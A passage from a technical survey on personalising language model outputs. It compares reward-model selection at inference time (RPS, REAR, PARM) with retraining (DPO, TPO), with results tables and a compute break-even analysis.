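| LoRe, alternative training | 85.0 | 41.1 |
| Random examples from the user in the prompt | n/a | 47.4 |
| Relevant examples from the user in the prompt | n/a | 48.9 |

Two reward models almost 20 points apart in ranking accuracy produced equally good titles, and two with the same accuracy produced titles whose scores differed by five points, although results for the alternative version of LoRe varied widely between runs. When each reward model judged its own guided output, the one trained for everyone scored that output above the unguided version 99.9% of the time, but the comparison with real titles showed a gain of only half a point. RPS also selects with a reward model, but other models and people judged its results, so its win rates don't have this problem.

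Putting a user's earlier choices in the prompt worked better than any reward model here, and it needs no training. With the smallest language model (half a billion parameters), though, it did worse than using no examples. Titles are a narrow test, because a researcher's new title may share words with their earlier titles on similar subjects regardless of style. In *PRISM-X*, adding a written description of the user to the prompt made people like the model less. So the benefit of adding information about a user depends on what the information is and how well the model can use it.

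### When does retraining become cheaper?

A training run has a fixed cost, while inference-time adjustment adds to the cost of every query. The number of queries at which the two total costs are equal can be calculated from the assumptions behind the earlier training estimate, but the results are not measurements.

Compared with writing a single response, RPS generates four more. If each is 500 tokens long and the model has 8 billion parameters, at two operations per parameter and token, this takes $3.2\times10^{13}$ operations. A 7-billion-parameter reward model then reads all five responses with the prompt, 600 tokens each, which takes $4.2\times10^{13}$. The total is about $7.4\times10^{13}$ operations per query. One DPO run was estimated at $4.6\times10^{18}$, so

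$$\frac{4.6\times10^{18}}{7.4\times10^{13}}\approx 62{,}000\ \text{queries}$$

A service that uses RPS for 1,000 queries a day would reach this point in two months. At a million queries a day, it would take an hour and a half.

Tuning increases the compute needed for retraining and raises the figure. The first four rows of the table use RPS. The last row uses REAR with 16 responses, which requires generating 15 extra responses and running one more pass over each of the 16 without the preference in the prompt.

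| Training compared with inference-time adjustment | Queries at equal cost |
|---|---|
| One DPO run | 62,000 |
| One TPO run | 124,000 |
| TPO, 15 settings | 1.9 million |
| TPO, 640 settings | 80 million |
| One DPO run, compared with REAR | 17,000 |

Slow generation, by contrast, lowers the first figure, which falls from 62,000 to 27,000 if generation reaches only 10% of the GPU's maximum speed, as assumed earlier for online training. Mao and colleagues measured 16.8 seconds per response on a GPU similar to Nvidia's A100, which has about a third of the H100's maximum speed. If a developer generated the extra responses one at a time at that rate, a DPO run on the same GPU would take as much GPU time as only about 550 queries. A busy service would process many requests together and generate responses far more efficiently.

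Scoring responses can also take longer than generating them. In measurements by Ma and colleagues, generating 64 short responses took 0.65 seconds, and scoring them with an 8-billion-parameter reward model took 2.4 seconds. For long answers, generation took about 11 seconds, longer than scoring. Their small network scored all 64 in 0.0001 seconds once it had the language model's internal representations, though part of the gap is because the reward models ran on slower software. A reward model that writes out its reasoning, such as P-GenRM, would generate more text for every query.

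The cost of human labels affects the comparison most. Even with slow generation, the $30,000 estimated earlier for 60,000 labels would pay for the extra GPU time of about 100 million RPS queries. If the developer already has the labels, or augments the data by a rule as RRM does, retraining can pay for itself within days on a popular service.

The win rates for RPS compare it with the best of five samples, so they probably understate its advantage over a single response. Robust training might help more or less than RPS does, even if both use the same resources.

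### Using both

Inference-time adjustment is cheaper for rare preferences and for services with little traffic, and it can start as soon as a user describes what they want. Developers can also change its settings without repeating safety checks on new weights, although the selected responses still need checking. Training is cheaper for a preference that many users share. It is also better when the model almost never writes a suitable response, because selection can only choose among the responses the model writes.

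A developer can apply RPS only to users whose preference vectors lie outside the training range. If those users send 5% of queries, the break-even point rises from 62,000 queries to about 1.2 million in total. The developer would have to recognise those users, which is easy if they state a preference vector and harder otherwise.

Mao and colleagues describe RPS as a complement to DRO, and in principle it could choose among the responses of a robustly trained policy. The combined gain might be smaller than the sum of the separate gains, because RPS is meant to help where the policy is weak, and training that removes the weakness also removes some of the benefit of RPS.

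Another combination trains only the component that steers the model. Using a separate reward model for each attribute takes a lot of computation when there are many attributes, so *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains a single reward model that takes the preference vector as an input. A small reward model can guide a larger language model, which the developer doesn't have to train. A new user's preference vector doesn't require further training either, provided that the reward model handles it well.

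Responses selected at inference time can also become training data, as they do in DPA. A developer could add the responses that RPS chooses to the next training round. Afterward, a single response might be as good as the best of five for the preferences that users request most often. The policy would also learn the reward model's mistakes, so people who hold those preferences should check a sample of the responses before training.
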